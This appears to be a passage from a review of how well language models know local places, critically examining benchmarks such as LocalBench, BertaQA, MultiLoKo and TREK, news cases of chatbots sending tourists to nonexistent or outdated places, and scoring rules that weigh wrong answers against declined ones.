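Stored answers suit questions about where something is, but an open description of a city has no single correct answer to store, so researchers have compared it with other descriptions. Jang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Place identity*, asked ChatGPT to describe the identity of each of 64 cities in ten bullet points. They converted every bullet point, and every sentence of the city's Wikipedia text, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. They matched each bullet point with the closest Wikipedia sentence, and the average similarity was 0.59 out of a maximum of 1.

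Jang and colleagues conclude that generative models have the potential to capture what makes cities distinguishable, but this is hard to tell from the scores for the text. Wikipedia's text on a large city covers so many subjects that a bland bullet point will probably be fairly similar to some sentence in it. In the published example for New York, a request for its "place identity" produced ten bullet points, four of which name something particular, such as Broadway or the Yankees. A request for its "urban identity" produced only generic phrases like "vibrant nightlife" and "rich history and heritage". Yet across all 64 cities, the two requests had almost the same average similarity to Wikipedia, 0.59 and 0.58. A better check would also compare New York's bullet points with Chicago's Wikipedia text, and give credit only for a closer match to New York's.

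The study did compare cities using pictures, which it generated with OpenAI's DALL·E 2. It also compared the pictures with Google Images results and asked 30 people to rate one pair per city. The automatic similarity scores correlated at only 0.23 with the human ratings, so the two mostly measured different things.

Later researchers have changed the method in useful ways. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) describes street-view images generated for every American state and state capital, and for just "USA". The generic set lets a tester check whether images of Nebraska differ from images of the country in general. *Can Cities Have Personalities?* (2026) criticises the reliance on short, free-form descriptions from a general model. It instead builds a separate chatbot for each city from documents about that city, gives the chatbot a standard personality questionnaire, and tests whether its answers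 respond to changes in the evidence. Such a chatbot may describe a city well, but its specificity comes from the documents, so the test no longer measures what the model had learned.

### Places without agreed borders

Ladders depend on agreement about which places contain others. There is usually agreement about countries, but often not about neighbourhoods. San Francisco's planning data treated Fisherman's Wharf as part of North Beach, but residents who took part in *Describing and Understanding Neighborhood Characteristics through Online Social Media* (2015) clearly regarded the two as separate, so a scorer using the city's data would have marked the residents wrong.

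Other places have no official border. Geographers call them vague cognitive regions, and they can be as small as a downtown or as large as the Bible Belt, an example from *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions* (Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026). A typical problem, from *Geographic Question Answering* (2021), is whether San Luis Obispo is part of Southern California. If 55% of residents say yes, neither "yes" nor "no" is fully correct, and the best available answer is that 55% of residents think it is. *Where Is Central Ohio?* (Xiao, 2025) uses logics with more than two truth values, so a town can be in the region, out of it or somewhere in between.

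*Large Language Models for Understanding Spatial Experience?* (Lin, 2026) compares models with people on two such problems, one of which uses Chicago neighbourhoods. The city has 77 official community areas, which date back more than a century, but residents who drew their neighbourhoods for researchers used 127 names often enough to analyse. GPT-4o received the same names and gave addresses for the corners of each neighbourhood. Most of its boundaries agreed with the residents' by more than 50%, but they were less likely to cover areas with fewer people or with larger non-White and Hispanic populations.

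The other comparison used answers from 232 people who had said whether each of 67 Ohio cities was in Central Ohio. Lin asked several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same question once for every human participant. When Lin pooled the replies and sorted the cities into "in", "not in" and "indeterminate", the models matched people well, with precision and recall above 0.8. But each model gave nearly the same replies every time, while people's replies varied much more. Telling a model to answer as a newcomer or a long-term resident made no noticeable difference.

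A model can agree with the majority and still vary too little in its answers. Suppose 55% of people put a town in Central Ohio and a model does so on every run. The model matches the majority verdict, but its share of "yes" replies is 45 percentage points too high. A test of vague regions should therefore compare shares of opinion as well as majority verdicts. It shouldn't require the shares to match exactly, though, because people also disagreed about Bexley, a suburb surrounded by Columbus, and some of them may have been mistaken. A chatbot could also give every user the same answer, that most people count the town as part of Central Ohio but many don't, as a well-informed resident would. The models in both comparisons have since been superseded, and newer ones might do better.

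### Confirming the finest details

The more specific the place, the fewer sources can confirm an answer. Ellinger and Groh stopped at the city because their data did not have a more exact place for everyone, even though their subjects are some of the best-documented people in history. They also mark an answer wrong if it is more detailed than the reference, because they cannot verify the extra detail. Lin's Chicago comparison left out neighbourhood names that few residents had used, which would include any known only to residents of a couple of streets.

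When a name has no match, the place may be invented or the database may be incomplete. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) reports that 31.1% of the venues that models named in five American cities had no match, and it counts them as nonexistent. It also suggests that some neighbourhoods have more small restaurants that are well known locally but leave little trace online. A tester who counts every unmatched name as false will penalise real local knowledge, such as a mention of the Rattler, but ignoring unmatched names lets a chatbot invent footbridges without penalty. Labelling them "unconfirmed" and asking residents is fairer but slow. A tester can also keep to a level with good public records, such as the counties that Gao and colleagues used for LocalBench, but a county is several levels above Mill Lane.

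## Benchmarks of local facts: LocalBench and what its scores show

LocalBench is a set of 14,782 questions with stored answers about 526 counties in 49 American states. Gao and colleagues published it in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. They chose counties partly because the county is the smallest American unit for which agencies consistently report social and economic statistics. Los Angeles County has nearly ten million residents and Loving County, Texas, has fewer than a hundred, so a county-level fact can cover more people than a city or fewer than a village.

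### How documents became questions

Public statistics, such as census tables, farm surveys and the register of historic places, supplied 6,120 of the questions. Half of these ask for a figure, and half ask how one county compares with another. They cover 34 indicators in 180 counties (60 urban, 60 suburban and 60 rural), or one question per indicator per county. Gao and colleagues chose the counties from the 681 that had data on every indicator, out of more than 3,000 in the country. Another 4,000 questions come from Reddit forums about particular places, using threads from January 2024 to March 2025. The remaining 4,662 come from local news articles published between April 2020 and December 2021.

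The threads and articles needed more work than the statistics. Gao and colleagues gave them to OpenAI's o3 model and told it to write questions that had exactly one correct answer and made sense to someone who had never seen the source. One example they give of a good question asks which fungus, linked to bird droppings, had raised health concerns in Honolulu. The model also wrote a few sentences of context that gave the date and county without revealing the answer.

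A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked each candidate against nine criteria. The question had to have a single factual answer, concern the county, avoid opinion, respect privacy, be safe, fit the date of its source, be neither trivial nor impossibly hard, and be clear. The stored answer had to be complete. Two graduate researchers had labelled 473 examples to train this filter. When a candidate failed, o3 received the reasons and tried again, up to three times. For example, "What do people think about the schools in Adams County?" failed because it invites opinions, and the feedback was to look for something measurable about education there. In total, 8,662 of 9,107 candidates (95%) passed. These totals are consistent, but the published counts for each round don't add up. The statistical questions did not go through this filter.

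Finally, o3 labelled each question with the matching parts of the localness framework. People checked samples of the filtering and the labelling. On 500 questions, the filter's decisions matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.94 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). On 200 questions, 98.5% of the labels put the question in the right domain.

These checks show that the software applied the criteria much as people would, but a question can meet all nine criteria and still have little to do with the county. The sample question in Gao and colleagues' paper asks when a research programme began monitoring Sperry Glacier, in Glacier National Park (the answer is 2005). It came from a news report for Missoula County, Montana, but the glacier is in Flathead County, to the north. The question therefore tests knowledge of something people in Missoula might read about rather than something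 in their county.

### How close a number has to be

Gao and colleagues count a numerical answer $\hat{y}$ as correct if it is within 2% of the true figure $y$:

$$\frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{|y|} < 0.02$$

If the true figure is zero, the model has to answer exactly zero. The table applies the rule to an invented county, using five of the real indicators.

| Indicator | True figure | Correct if between |
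|---|---|---|
| Votes cast in the 2020 presidential election | 18,400 | 18,032 and 18,768 |
| Average journey to work | 25.6 minutes | 25.09 and 26.11 minutes |
| Hispanic or Latino share of residents | 4.1% | 4.02% and 4.18% |
| Average household size | 2.50 | 2.45 and 2.55 |
| Median year in which homeowners moved in | 2008 | 1968 and 2048 |

A model that gave the commute as 25 minutes or the Hispanic share as 4% would be wrong, though most people would accept either answer. Household size is easier, because a model that always gave the national average would be right for many counties.

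The move-in year is almost impossible to get wrong, because a 2% margin on 2008 is 40 years. Percentage error suits quantities with a true zero, such as votes or minutes, but not calendar years. If Gao and colleagues applied the rule as written and used every indicator equally often, almost any plausible year would be marked correct on nearly 3% of the numerical questions, while the lowest-scoring model got only 2.2% of all numerical questions right.

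### What the models scored

Gao and colleagues tested eleven models available in mid-2025 and retested two of them with web search. The table shows the main results for all but two smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. A language model scored the non-numerical answers, and its rankings sometimes differ from those of the text-matching measures that Gao and colleagues also report.

| Model | Non-numerical questions correct | Numerical questions correct |
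|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.7% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.7% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 27.3% | 6.6% |

The best LocalBench scores were 56.8% on non-numerical questions and 15.5% on numerical ones. Nobody appears to have published LocalBench scores for a model released in 2026. Gao and Thebault-Spieker built a follow-up benchmark from the same kinds of sources. They again found that models did poorly on numerical questions, and that models did better on concrete, physical questions than on relational and cognitive ones. The study's abstract does not name the models.

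The numerical scores are less precise than they look. Half of LocalBench's 6,120 questions is 3,060, but the numerical scores probably come from only 226 questions. Every percentage that Gao and colleagues report for numerical questions, including the answer rates, matches a whole number of questions out of 226 after rounding. For example, 15.5% is 35 out of 226, and 6.2% is 14. There are 18 different percentages, not counting 100%, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the scores do come from 226 questions, the 95% interval around the top score runs from about 11% to 21%, roughly twice as wide as the published one. Six or seven of GPT-4.1's 14 correct answers could be move-in years.

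The non-numerical scores may include some lucky guesses. Gao and colleagues do not say which group includes the questions that compare two counties. If these questions are in the non-numerical group, they make up about a quarter of it. A model that guessed "higher" or "lower" at random would get about half of them right, which would add 13 points to its score.

### What web search changed

Gao and colleagues report in their abstract that search improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 points and reduced that of the GPT models by 11.4 points. The Gemini figure compares two different models, Gemini 2.5 Pro with search (56.8%) and the smaller, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash without it (43.2%). Search improved Pro's own accuracy by 4.3 points. Gao and colleagues make the same mistake with the numerical questions, reporting a gain of 5.3 points for Gemini although Pro scored 12.8% both with and without search.

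The GPT figure is correct. With search, GPT-4.1's score fell from 47.0% to 35.6% on non-numerical questions, but it rose from 6.2% to 15.5% on numerical questions, the best result of any model. Search gave Gemini a modest gain on non-numerical questions and no gain on numerical ones.

The paper does not explain why GPT-4.1 did worse on text. With search, it declined to answer about 7% of the questions, which could account for at most 7 of the 11.4 points. It may have found pages about the wrong town or a later year, or found the right page and misread it. The two companies' search tools also return different pages, so the results cannot show whether the models or the tools made the difference. Gao and colleagues nevertheless attribute the difference to how the models' architectures process what they retrieve.

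### Is the architecture to blame?

Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the low scores in general to "fundamental architectural limitations rather than simple knowledge gaps". They argue that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, has no explicit mechanism for spatial reasoning, and they call for new designs with geographic modules. Their main evidence is that bigger models did no better. Qwen3-14B scored 27.5% on non-numerical questions, and Qwen3-235B-A22B, with about 17 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 27.3%.

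Missing information would also produce a plateau like this. If Alibaba's training data contained little American local news, a larger network would have no more of it to learn. The transformer design cannot be what held the Qwen models below 30%, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a transformer and scored nearly twice as high as any of them.

Gao and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each word, may perform poorly on local knowledge. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, did as well on non-numerical questions as Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters. On numerical questions, the largest mixture-of-experts model scored highest of the five Qwen models. That result is based on perhaps 226 questions, so it is weak evidence for any claim, including that size does not help.

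Testing the architectural explanation requires varying either the architecture or the training data while keeping the other the same. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024) varied the training data in *BERTAQA*. They used 4,756 trivia questions, originally written in Basque and professionally translated into English, each with three possible answers. About half concern the Basque Country, and the rest are of general interest. One local question is where the pelota champion Julian Retegi was born. When they continued training Meta's Llama 2 70B on Basque text, its score on the local questions in English rose from 49.2% to 62.6%, while its score on the general-interest questions fell from 77.7% to 73.6%. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports a similar result for a later base model, whose score on the local questions in Basque rose from 43.7% to 65.7% after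 such training.

Unlike LocalBench, BertaQA also includes global questions from the same source as its local ones. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, answered 91.7% of the global questions correctly in English, but only 72.2% of the local ones. Its high global score means that the lower local score cannot be explained simply by trouble with trivia or multiple choice. The raw gap understates the difference, because guessing earns 33.3%. After correcting for guessing, the scores are about 88% and 58%.

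Numbers are a harder case, because a model might fail to reproduce a statistic even if it was in the training data. But transformers can learn local quantities at least roughly. *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (2026) cites GeoLLM, earlier work in which language models trained further on map data accurately predicted population density and wealth. This is easier than LocalBench's task because a model can infer from a map that a district is crowded, but not how many votes were cast there to within 2%.

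Some evidence supports changing how models represent location. In experiments on two cities, *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that coordinates written as ordinary text were enough for models to recall places they had seen in training. Special numerical encodings of location helped them describe areas that the researchers had withheld. Such a change might therefore help a model make sensible guesses about an undocumented neighbourhood, but most LocalBench questions are about particular facts, which a model must have read or look up.

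Much of LocalBench would be hard for any system that answers from memory. Ten of its 34 indicators are 2018 rates per 1,000 residents for businesses with no paid employees, usually sole traders. One is the rate of such businesses in information industries. Web pages rarely mention these rates, and an ordinary search may not find them either, since calculating them may require dividing one official figure by another.

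GPT-4o may also have done so much worse than GPT-4.1 partly because of when its training data ends. OpenAI gives that date as October 2023, and all the Reddit threads were posted later. When Gao and colleagues later audited the errors on LocalBench, four types, including factual gaps and outdated information, together made up 76.7% of the errors.

Giving each model the relevant article or table would help show whether it failed because it lacked the information or because it used the information incorrectly. *CivicBench* (2026) takes a similar approach with 400 tasks that require looking up and computing answers from the public data of Austin, Boston, Chicago and San Francisco. When the data are too coarse for a question, the correct response is to say so and give the most detailed answer the data support.

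Searching the web does not always answer local questions, however. Etxaniz and colleagues searched for answers to 50 local questions that the best models had missed, and could not find answers to 16. Some answers had changed over time, such as the broadcast times of a television programme.

### Would a resident know?

LocalBench has no scores from residents, so nobody knows whether a local would score above or below 56.8%. A longtime resident of a county would probably know whether it had one public library or several and roughly how long people spend driving to work, but hardly anyone would know the rate of one-person information businesses. On the numerical questions, a typical resident might well score lower than Gemini.

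The framework labels don't make these questions more local. LocalBench files the rate of one-person arts and entertainment businesses under temporal presence, the dimension for growing up in a place or living there for long. It files average household size under social and community engagement, and most of its questions on emotional connection are also about census figures. Overall, 24% of the questions count as relational, compared with 58% of the mentions in people's definitions of being local.

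The questions from Reddit and the news are closer to what residents know, but the instructions to o3 excluded much of the best material. They list "Which business do people like?" as an unacceptable question because it has no single correct answer. Yet judges in the localness game asked for local recommendations most often. If Sedgewater had a Reddit forum, a thread about bread might produce a question about the year the bakery on Mill Lane opened, but the instructions would exclude a question about whether its bread is good.

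These choices make LocalBench easy to score, and it is a reasonable test of whether a model has absorbed local documents. Testing whether the model knows what locals know would require another step, such as asking residents and people from elsewhere the same questions and keeping only those that residents answer correctly much more often. That would remove questions about business rates, which neither group would know, and about facts famous enough that both would.

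### When "local" means a country or a language

Several other benchmarks use the word "local" for much larger areas. *MAPLE* (2026) introduced the LocalNewsQA benchmark, in which it refers to one of 17 countries. In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) use it for knowledge relevant to the speakers of one of 31 languages. They took passages from each language's most visited Wikipedia pages and had annotators rate how local each topic was, from 1 (such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (such as YouTube). They kept topics rated 3 or below, and native speakers wrote 500 questions per language.

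The best of the 11 models that Hupkes and Bogoychev tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched a stored answer exactly on 34.4% of questions on average, and its scores in its best and worst languages differed by 34.8 points. Exact matching is strict, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 4.8% on the English questions because the scoring software could not parse its replies. The questions also differ in difficulty between languages. Tagalog had the second-highest average score, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were easier.

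Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.1 points higher on average when Hupkes and Bogoychev asked about a topic in the topic's own language than when they translated the question into English. Of the questions it answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it answered only 46% correctly in both. Testing only in English may therefore underestimate a model's local knowledge.

Translating questions from English into other languages causes a different problem, because a model can answer them well in Thai without knowing much about Thailand. For some languages, scores on translated questions differed from scores on locally written ones by more than 20 points.

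Later models score higher, though only partial results exist. On the English-sourced part of MultiLoKo, *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports 65.2 for GPT-5 and 60.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) attributes even the best models' low MultiLoKo scores to how obscure the facts are.

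*MSQA* (2026) tests models from 2026 on questions written natively in 11 languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 68.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 52.8. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French but 11.3 in Chinese. *MSQA* concludes that a model's cultural knowledge tracks its likely exposure to relevant training text more closely than it tracks its general fluency. This again suggests that missing text is a bigger problem than architecture, at least at the level of countries and languages.

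Measuring how scores change as places get smaller requires giving models the same task at several geographic levels. *LoFTI* (Simon, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) did this for India. It gave models 1,100 short factual texts about things outside India and asked for an equivalent text about India as a whole, a particular state or a particular city. For example, a text about the Statue of Liberty might become one about Gujarat's Statue of Unity. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose a suitable equivalent, and how often it also got every detail right.

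| Target | Suitable equivalent | Every detail correct |
|---|---|---|
| India | 85% | 67% |
| A state | 80% | 63% |
| A city | 75% | 56% |

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the pattern is still informative. In one case, the text was about a Swedish athlete in throwing events, and the target was Khandra, the home village of the Olympic javelin champion Neeraj Chopra. GPT-4 wrote about the sprinter Milkha Singh and falsely placed him in Khandra. The decline comes partly from gaps in the model's knowledge and partly from the task, which gets harder for smaller places. India has many waterfalls and Olympic athletes to choose from, but a small city may have only one suitable equivalent or none.

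Search also helped here, but not enough to close the gap. In a sample of 250 texts, Simon and colleagues gave the open model Mixtral evidence from the web and had it rewrite its answers. The share of texts with every detail correct rose from 38% to 61% for India as a whole and from 20% to 34% for cities.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) includes a preliminary run on a single building, the Donald L. Conner House, which is on the US National Register of Historic Places. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly recalled its architect, address and year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 gave only five facts and missed all three of these. GPT-5.4 named the wrong architect and wrongly placed the house in Norman, Oklahoma. One house is not enough to rank three models, but the errors are of different kinds. A reader could tell that Claude's answer lacked an address, but would have no reason to doubt the location GPT-5.4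 gave.

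## False suggestions: places that do not exist, have closed or lie elsewhere

A false address can send someone on a wasted journey, and catching it may take several checks. The chatbot that recommended Hartley's on Canal Street made two errors. The bakery had shut, and the street was in the next town. A map search for the name might turn up an old listing and reveal neither error. The table divides false suggestions into five kinds, with invented examples from Sedgewater.

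| False suggestion | Example | Check | Where the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented place | A cheese shop that never existed | Map database | Small businesses may be missing, and loose matching may accept a made-up name |
| Closed or moved business | Hartley's, four years after it shut | Current status, address and opening hours | Listings can outlive the business |
| Real place in the wrong town | A café on Canal Street | Distance from the place in the question | The next town may be close on the map but across a river |
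| Outdated event | Last year's regatta date | Date on the organiser's page | Old pages may omit the year, and organisers may not announce a cancellation |
| Wrong official | The previous mayor | The council's own list | Lists can lag behind a resignation |

A missing map entry doesn't prove that a business was invented. Searching several databases first leaves fewer names to ask residents about.

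The tester also has to check each answer against the facts on the day the user asked. Recommending Hartley's would have been correct five years ago. A tester who uses a two-year-old map will accept shops that have since closed and mark a new bakery as invented.

### Travellers sent to the wrong place

*AI is sending people to places that don't exist* (2025), a BBC article reposted on the site QOSHE, describes two tourists in rural Peru who planned to hike alone to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, who runs a trekking company, overheard them and looked at their screenshot of the description. He told the BBC that the name combined two places unrelated to the description. According to ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster*, the pair had already spent nearly $160 to reach a rural road without a guide. A map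 search that accepted partial matches might have returned one of the real places, so a checker should compare the full name and the type of feature.

Searching the web can also fail to expose an invented place, because a web page may describe it. In January 2026, visitors were turning up in Weldborough, Tasmania, looking for hot springs that do not exist. Travel Tomorrow, citing ABC News, traces the error to an AI-written blog post by a tour company, which had listed the springs among Tasmania's seven best. Weldborough is real, so checking only that the town exists would not have caught the mistake.

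In September 2026, more than ten coaches of tourists arrived in Jurilovca, Romania, for a fish-soup festival that was not being held that year. The mayor then asked ChatGPT and got the answer that the festival was on that weekend, as Tescan (2026) reports in *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival*. According to Europa FM's *Tulcea* (2026), the local authorities had announced that there would be no festival, so checking their announcement would have caught the error. Europa FM reports thousands of visitors, while Tescan reports hundreds.

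It is unclear how many of the tourists came because of ChatGPT. Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026) reports that the false news first appeared on social media and that ChatGPT later confirmed it. DCNews also blames travel agencies in the headline of *Sute de turiști au ajuns la un Festival al Borșului Lipovenesc* (2026). The mayor's question shows that ChatGPT gave the wrong answer, but not how many visitors had asked it. The title of the OECD's incident record, *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026), misclassifies the error by calling the festival nonexistent. The festival was real, but the schedule was outdated, so looking up its name would not have helped.

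### The audit of LocalBench errors

News reports show what can go wrong but not how often. For *Collective Narrative Grounding*, Gao and colleagues sorted 1,000 wrong answers on LocalBench into eight categories. The table gives the four largest, with an example of each from the paper.

| Error | Share of failures | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Factual gap | 31.8% | Failing to find a bus route that a resident asks about |
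| Cultural misunderstanding | 23.4% | Calling an area a nightlife hotspot when someone asks if it is safe to walk there at night |
| Geographic confusion | 12.4% | Asking whether the user meant the next city |
| Temporal misalignment | 9.1% | Giving last year's festival date |

The audit's categories of geographic confusion and temporal misalignment roughly match the wrong-town and out-of-date errors, and together they make up 21.5% of the failures. The audit doesn't report separate figures for invented places or wrong officials. These would probably count as factual gaps, along with many other mistakes. Each failure has only one label, so an answer with both geographic and temporal errors, like the one about Hartley's, would be counted under only one of them.

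These shares are a poor measure of how often a chatbot gives someone bad directions. LocalBench excludes questions about which businesses people like, and many of the failures on it are wrong statistics. Gao and colleagues also chose the 1,000 failures by task type, data source and model. If they took equal numbers from each group, the shares would differ from those among all errors on the benchmark.

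A second table in the same paper gives 67.3% for knowledge gaps, 23.4% for cultural disconnect, 15.8% for temporal lag and 12.1% for source absence. Only the cultural figure matches the text. The four add up to 118.6%, so they cannot be shares of errors with one label each. If source absence were one of the eight categories at 12.1%, it would rank above temporal misalignment, which is fourth in the text at 9.1%. The second table may allow several labels per error, but the paper does not explain the difference. The figures in the text are safer to use because they at least add up to the stated total of 76.7%.

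Gao and colleagues propose that residents' stories could fix most of the errors in the four main categories. Such stories could explain why people avoid a street after dark, but a story about last year's festival will not give this year's date.

### Tests of travel plans

Travel-planning benchmarks can check for several kinds of false suggestion automatically, because a plan names places and times. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models tools to search a new database of 212,530 fictional records covering 375 cities. Its software checks that each hotel and attraction is in the database under the right city, that visits fit the opening hours, and that the traveller has time to get from one stop to the next. A plan fails if it includes even one invented hotel, flight, attraction or hire car.

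OpenAI's GPT-5.6 invented nothing on 94.9% of tasks, compared with 94.6% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 and 60.0% for the worst model, Qwen3-Next-80B. But a plan with no inventions could still be unworkable. GPT-5.6 met the opening-hours and travel-time requirements on 86.3% of tasks, while DeepSeek-V3.2 met them on only 14.1%. GPT-5.6 passed every check on only 46.2% of the tasks that had a solution, mostly because it missed travellers' unstated needs.

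Qi and colleagues can score every plan exactly because their data is fictional, but this also removes a common cause of false suggestions, since their database can't be out of date. The test therefore measures whether a model keeps to the information it receives, and a model that did so perfectly could still recommend Hartley's from an outdated listing.

Benchmarks also differ in how much an invention costs. *Trip+* (2026) groups its pass/fail checks into structure, evidence and whether the plan can be carried out, and averages the three scores:

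$$F = \frac{D_{\text{structure}} + D_{\text{evidence}} + D_{\text{operability}}}{3}$$

A plan that failed every evidence check but passed all the others would still score 0.67 for feasibility. This average helps developers see partial progress, but a well-structured plan is little use to a traveller whose hotel does not exist.

The problem of missing businesses returns when a benchmark uses real data. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 422,120 restaurants, 89,224 hotels and 5,622 attractions in 40 Chinese cities, and counts anything outside this collection as a hallucination. But the collection excludes restaurants and hotels that lacked a price, category or rating, so a popular noodle shop that nobody had rated online would count as invented.

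GPT-4o passed the feasibility test on 96.6% of 703 requests, OpenAI's o1-mini on 78.0%, and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on 49.8%, though all three models are now old. A plan also failed if it left out something essential, such as a place to stay, so these figures don't measure how often the models invented places.

Human raters can judge places that are missing from a database. *AskNearby* (Niu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares its neighbourhood app in Shenzhen with chatbots and map services. Three trained raters judged the answers without knowing which system had produced each one. The chatbots could also search an external collection of local information. The table shows how often answers contained nonexistent or wrong local information, such as a fictitious attraction or a wrong price, and how often the results were both close enough and available at the right time.

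| System | False local information | Close enough and available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 64.2% |
| Baidu Maps | 3.0% | 50.0% |
| AskNearby | 2.5% | 83.8% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave false information equally often, but DeepSeek's results were usable much more often. Baidu Maps rarely gave false information, yet half its results were too far away or unavailable at the time. It made one potentially serious error, giving a nonexistent address to someone looking for nearby healthcare.

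Niu and colleagues were evaluating their own product, so the comparison between systems needs independent confirmation. Their test of AskNearby without its location search is more informative. Removing it cut the share of usable results from 83.8% to 58.7%, but raised false information only from 2.5% to 4.5%. Most of the additional unusable results without a distance check were real places that were no use to the person asking.

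### Scoring answers that a model declines to give

A chatbot that lacks a bakery's opening hours can guess or answer "I don't know." Ordinary accuracy gives no points for a wrong guess or for "I don't know," so guessing can only raise a model's score. "I don't know" is better for the newcomer to Sedgewater, who can then phone the bakery instead of risking a walk to a locked door.

Models with the same accuracy score can differ widely in how often they answer. On LocalBench's numerical questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both scored 6.2% for accuracy, but GPT-4o gave a substantive answer to 39.8% of the questions and GPT-4.1 to all of them. Gao and colleagues do not state whether accuracy is a share of all the questions or only of those a model answered. If it covers all the questions, GPT-4o was right 15.6% of the time when it answered (6.2 divided by 39.8), compared with 6.2% for GPT-4.1. If it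 covers only answered questions, the two models were equally accurate when they answered, and GPT-4o got 2.5% of all the questions right, compared with 6.2% for GPT-4.1.

The published percentages appear to be shares of all the questions, not only those each system answered. They fit a total of 226 questions, of which GPT-4o would have answered 90. GPT-4o's 6.2% matches 14 correct answers out of 226, but no whole number out of 90 gives that figure, since five would be 5.6% and six would be 6.7%. Similar arithmetic rules out the answered-only reading for five of the other six systems that declined some questions. The figures for the sixth, Qwen3-32B, fit both readings.

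On this reading, GPT-4.1 attempted 136 more questions than GPT-4o and got no more right. GPT-4o may have answered the easier questions, such as those about move-in years, so this doesn't prove that it knew more. Comparing both models on the 90 questions GPT-4o answered would show whether it was more accurate or just more selective.

A tester can make errors count by subtracting a penalty:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - cW}{N}$$

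Here $R$ is the number of right answers, $W$ the number of wrong answers, $N$ the number of questions and $c$ the penalty for an error. Declined questions add nothing to the score. The table shows this score for five of the systems, using counts calculated from the published percentages and a total of 226 questions.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, $c = 0$ | Score, $c = 0.1$ | Score, $c = 1$ |
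|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35 | 173 | 18 | 15.5% | 7.8% | −61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 197 | 0 | 12.8% | 4.1% | −74.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 | 187 | 20 | 8.4% | 0.1% | −74.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 76 | 136 | 6.2% | 2.8% | −27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 212 | 0 | 6.2% | −3.2% | −87.6% |

Even a small penalty for errors separates GPT-4o from GPT-4.1 and moves it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deducting a full point per error gives GPT-4o the best score of all 13 systems on LocalBench, but a chatbot that declined every question would beat them all with a score of zero. GPT-4o overtakes the search-enabled GPT-4.1 only when the penalty reaches about 0.22 points per error, and both scores are already below zero at that point.

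The penalty should therefore reflect how much an error would harm the user. With a penalty of $c$, answering improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than $c/(1+c)$. A model should answer if it is more than 9% sure when the penalty is 0.1, which might suit a quiz, but the threshold rises to 50% when the penalty is 1 and 75% when it is 3. The tourists in Peru would have wanted a high threshold. Because users differ, a tester should publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers so that others can apply their own penalty.

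A test can include questions for which declining is the only correct response. *TREK* has 267 impossible tasks. A third require a hotel, attraction or type of car that does not exist, a third require a flight that does not exist, and a third have too small a budget. A model scores only if it refuses and gives the right reason, which GPT-5.6 did on 97.0% of these tasks. A model that always gave the budget as its reason would score 33.3%, more than Amazon's Nova-2-Lite (28.8%) or Qwen3-Next-80B (23.2%). Qi and colleagues report these results separately from those for solvable tasks, on which a model that refused everything would score zero.

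Many useful answers fall between a firm claim and a refusal. Suppose the chatbot told the newcomer that the bakery on Mill Lane opened at seven according to a listing from last year, and suggested phoning first. If the bakery now opens at eight, a scorer that compared only the times would mark this answer wrong, just as it would a confident claim that the bakery opens at seven. A tester could credit the warning by using a separate category for answers that give the date of their information and recommend a check.

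## Unsuitable suggestions: answers that are right elsewhere or rest on stereotypes

The farm shop outside Sedgewater exists, but it is no use to a newcomer without a car. The towpath to the old lock is a lovely walk in June but is half under water in February.

An answer is unsuitable if it is true, locally or elsewhere, but doesn't fit the circumstances in which the user would act on it. Those circumstances include the country and its laws, the season, local customs, the services within reach and the user's own situation. A tester can catch a false answer by checking it against facts about the town, but catching an unsuitable one also requires checking it against the user's situation, and the user has often said very little.

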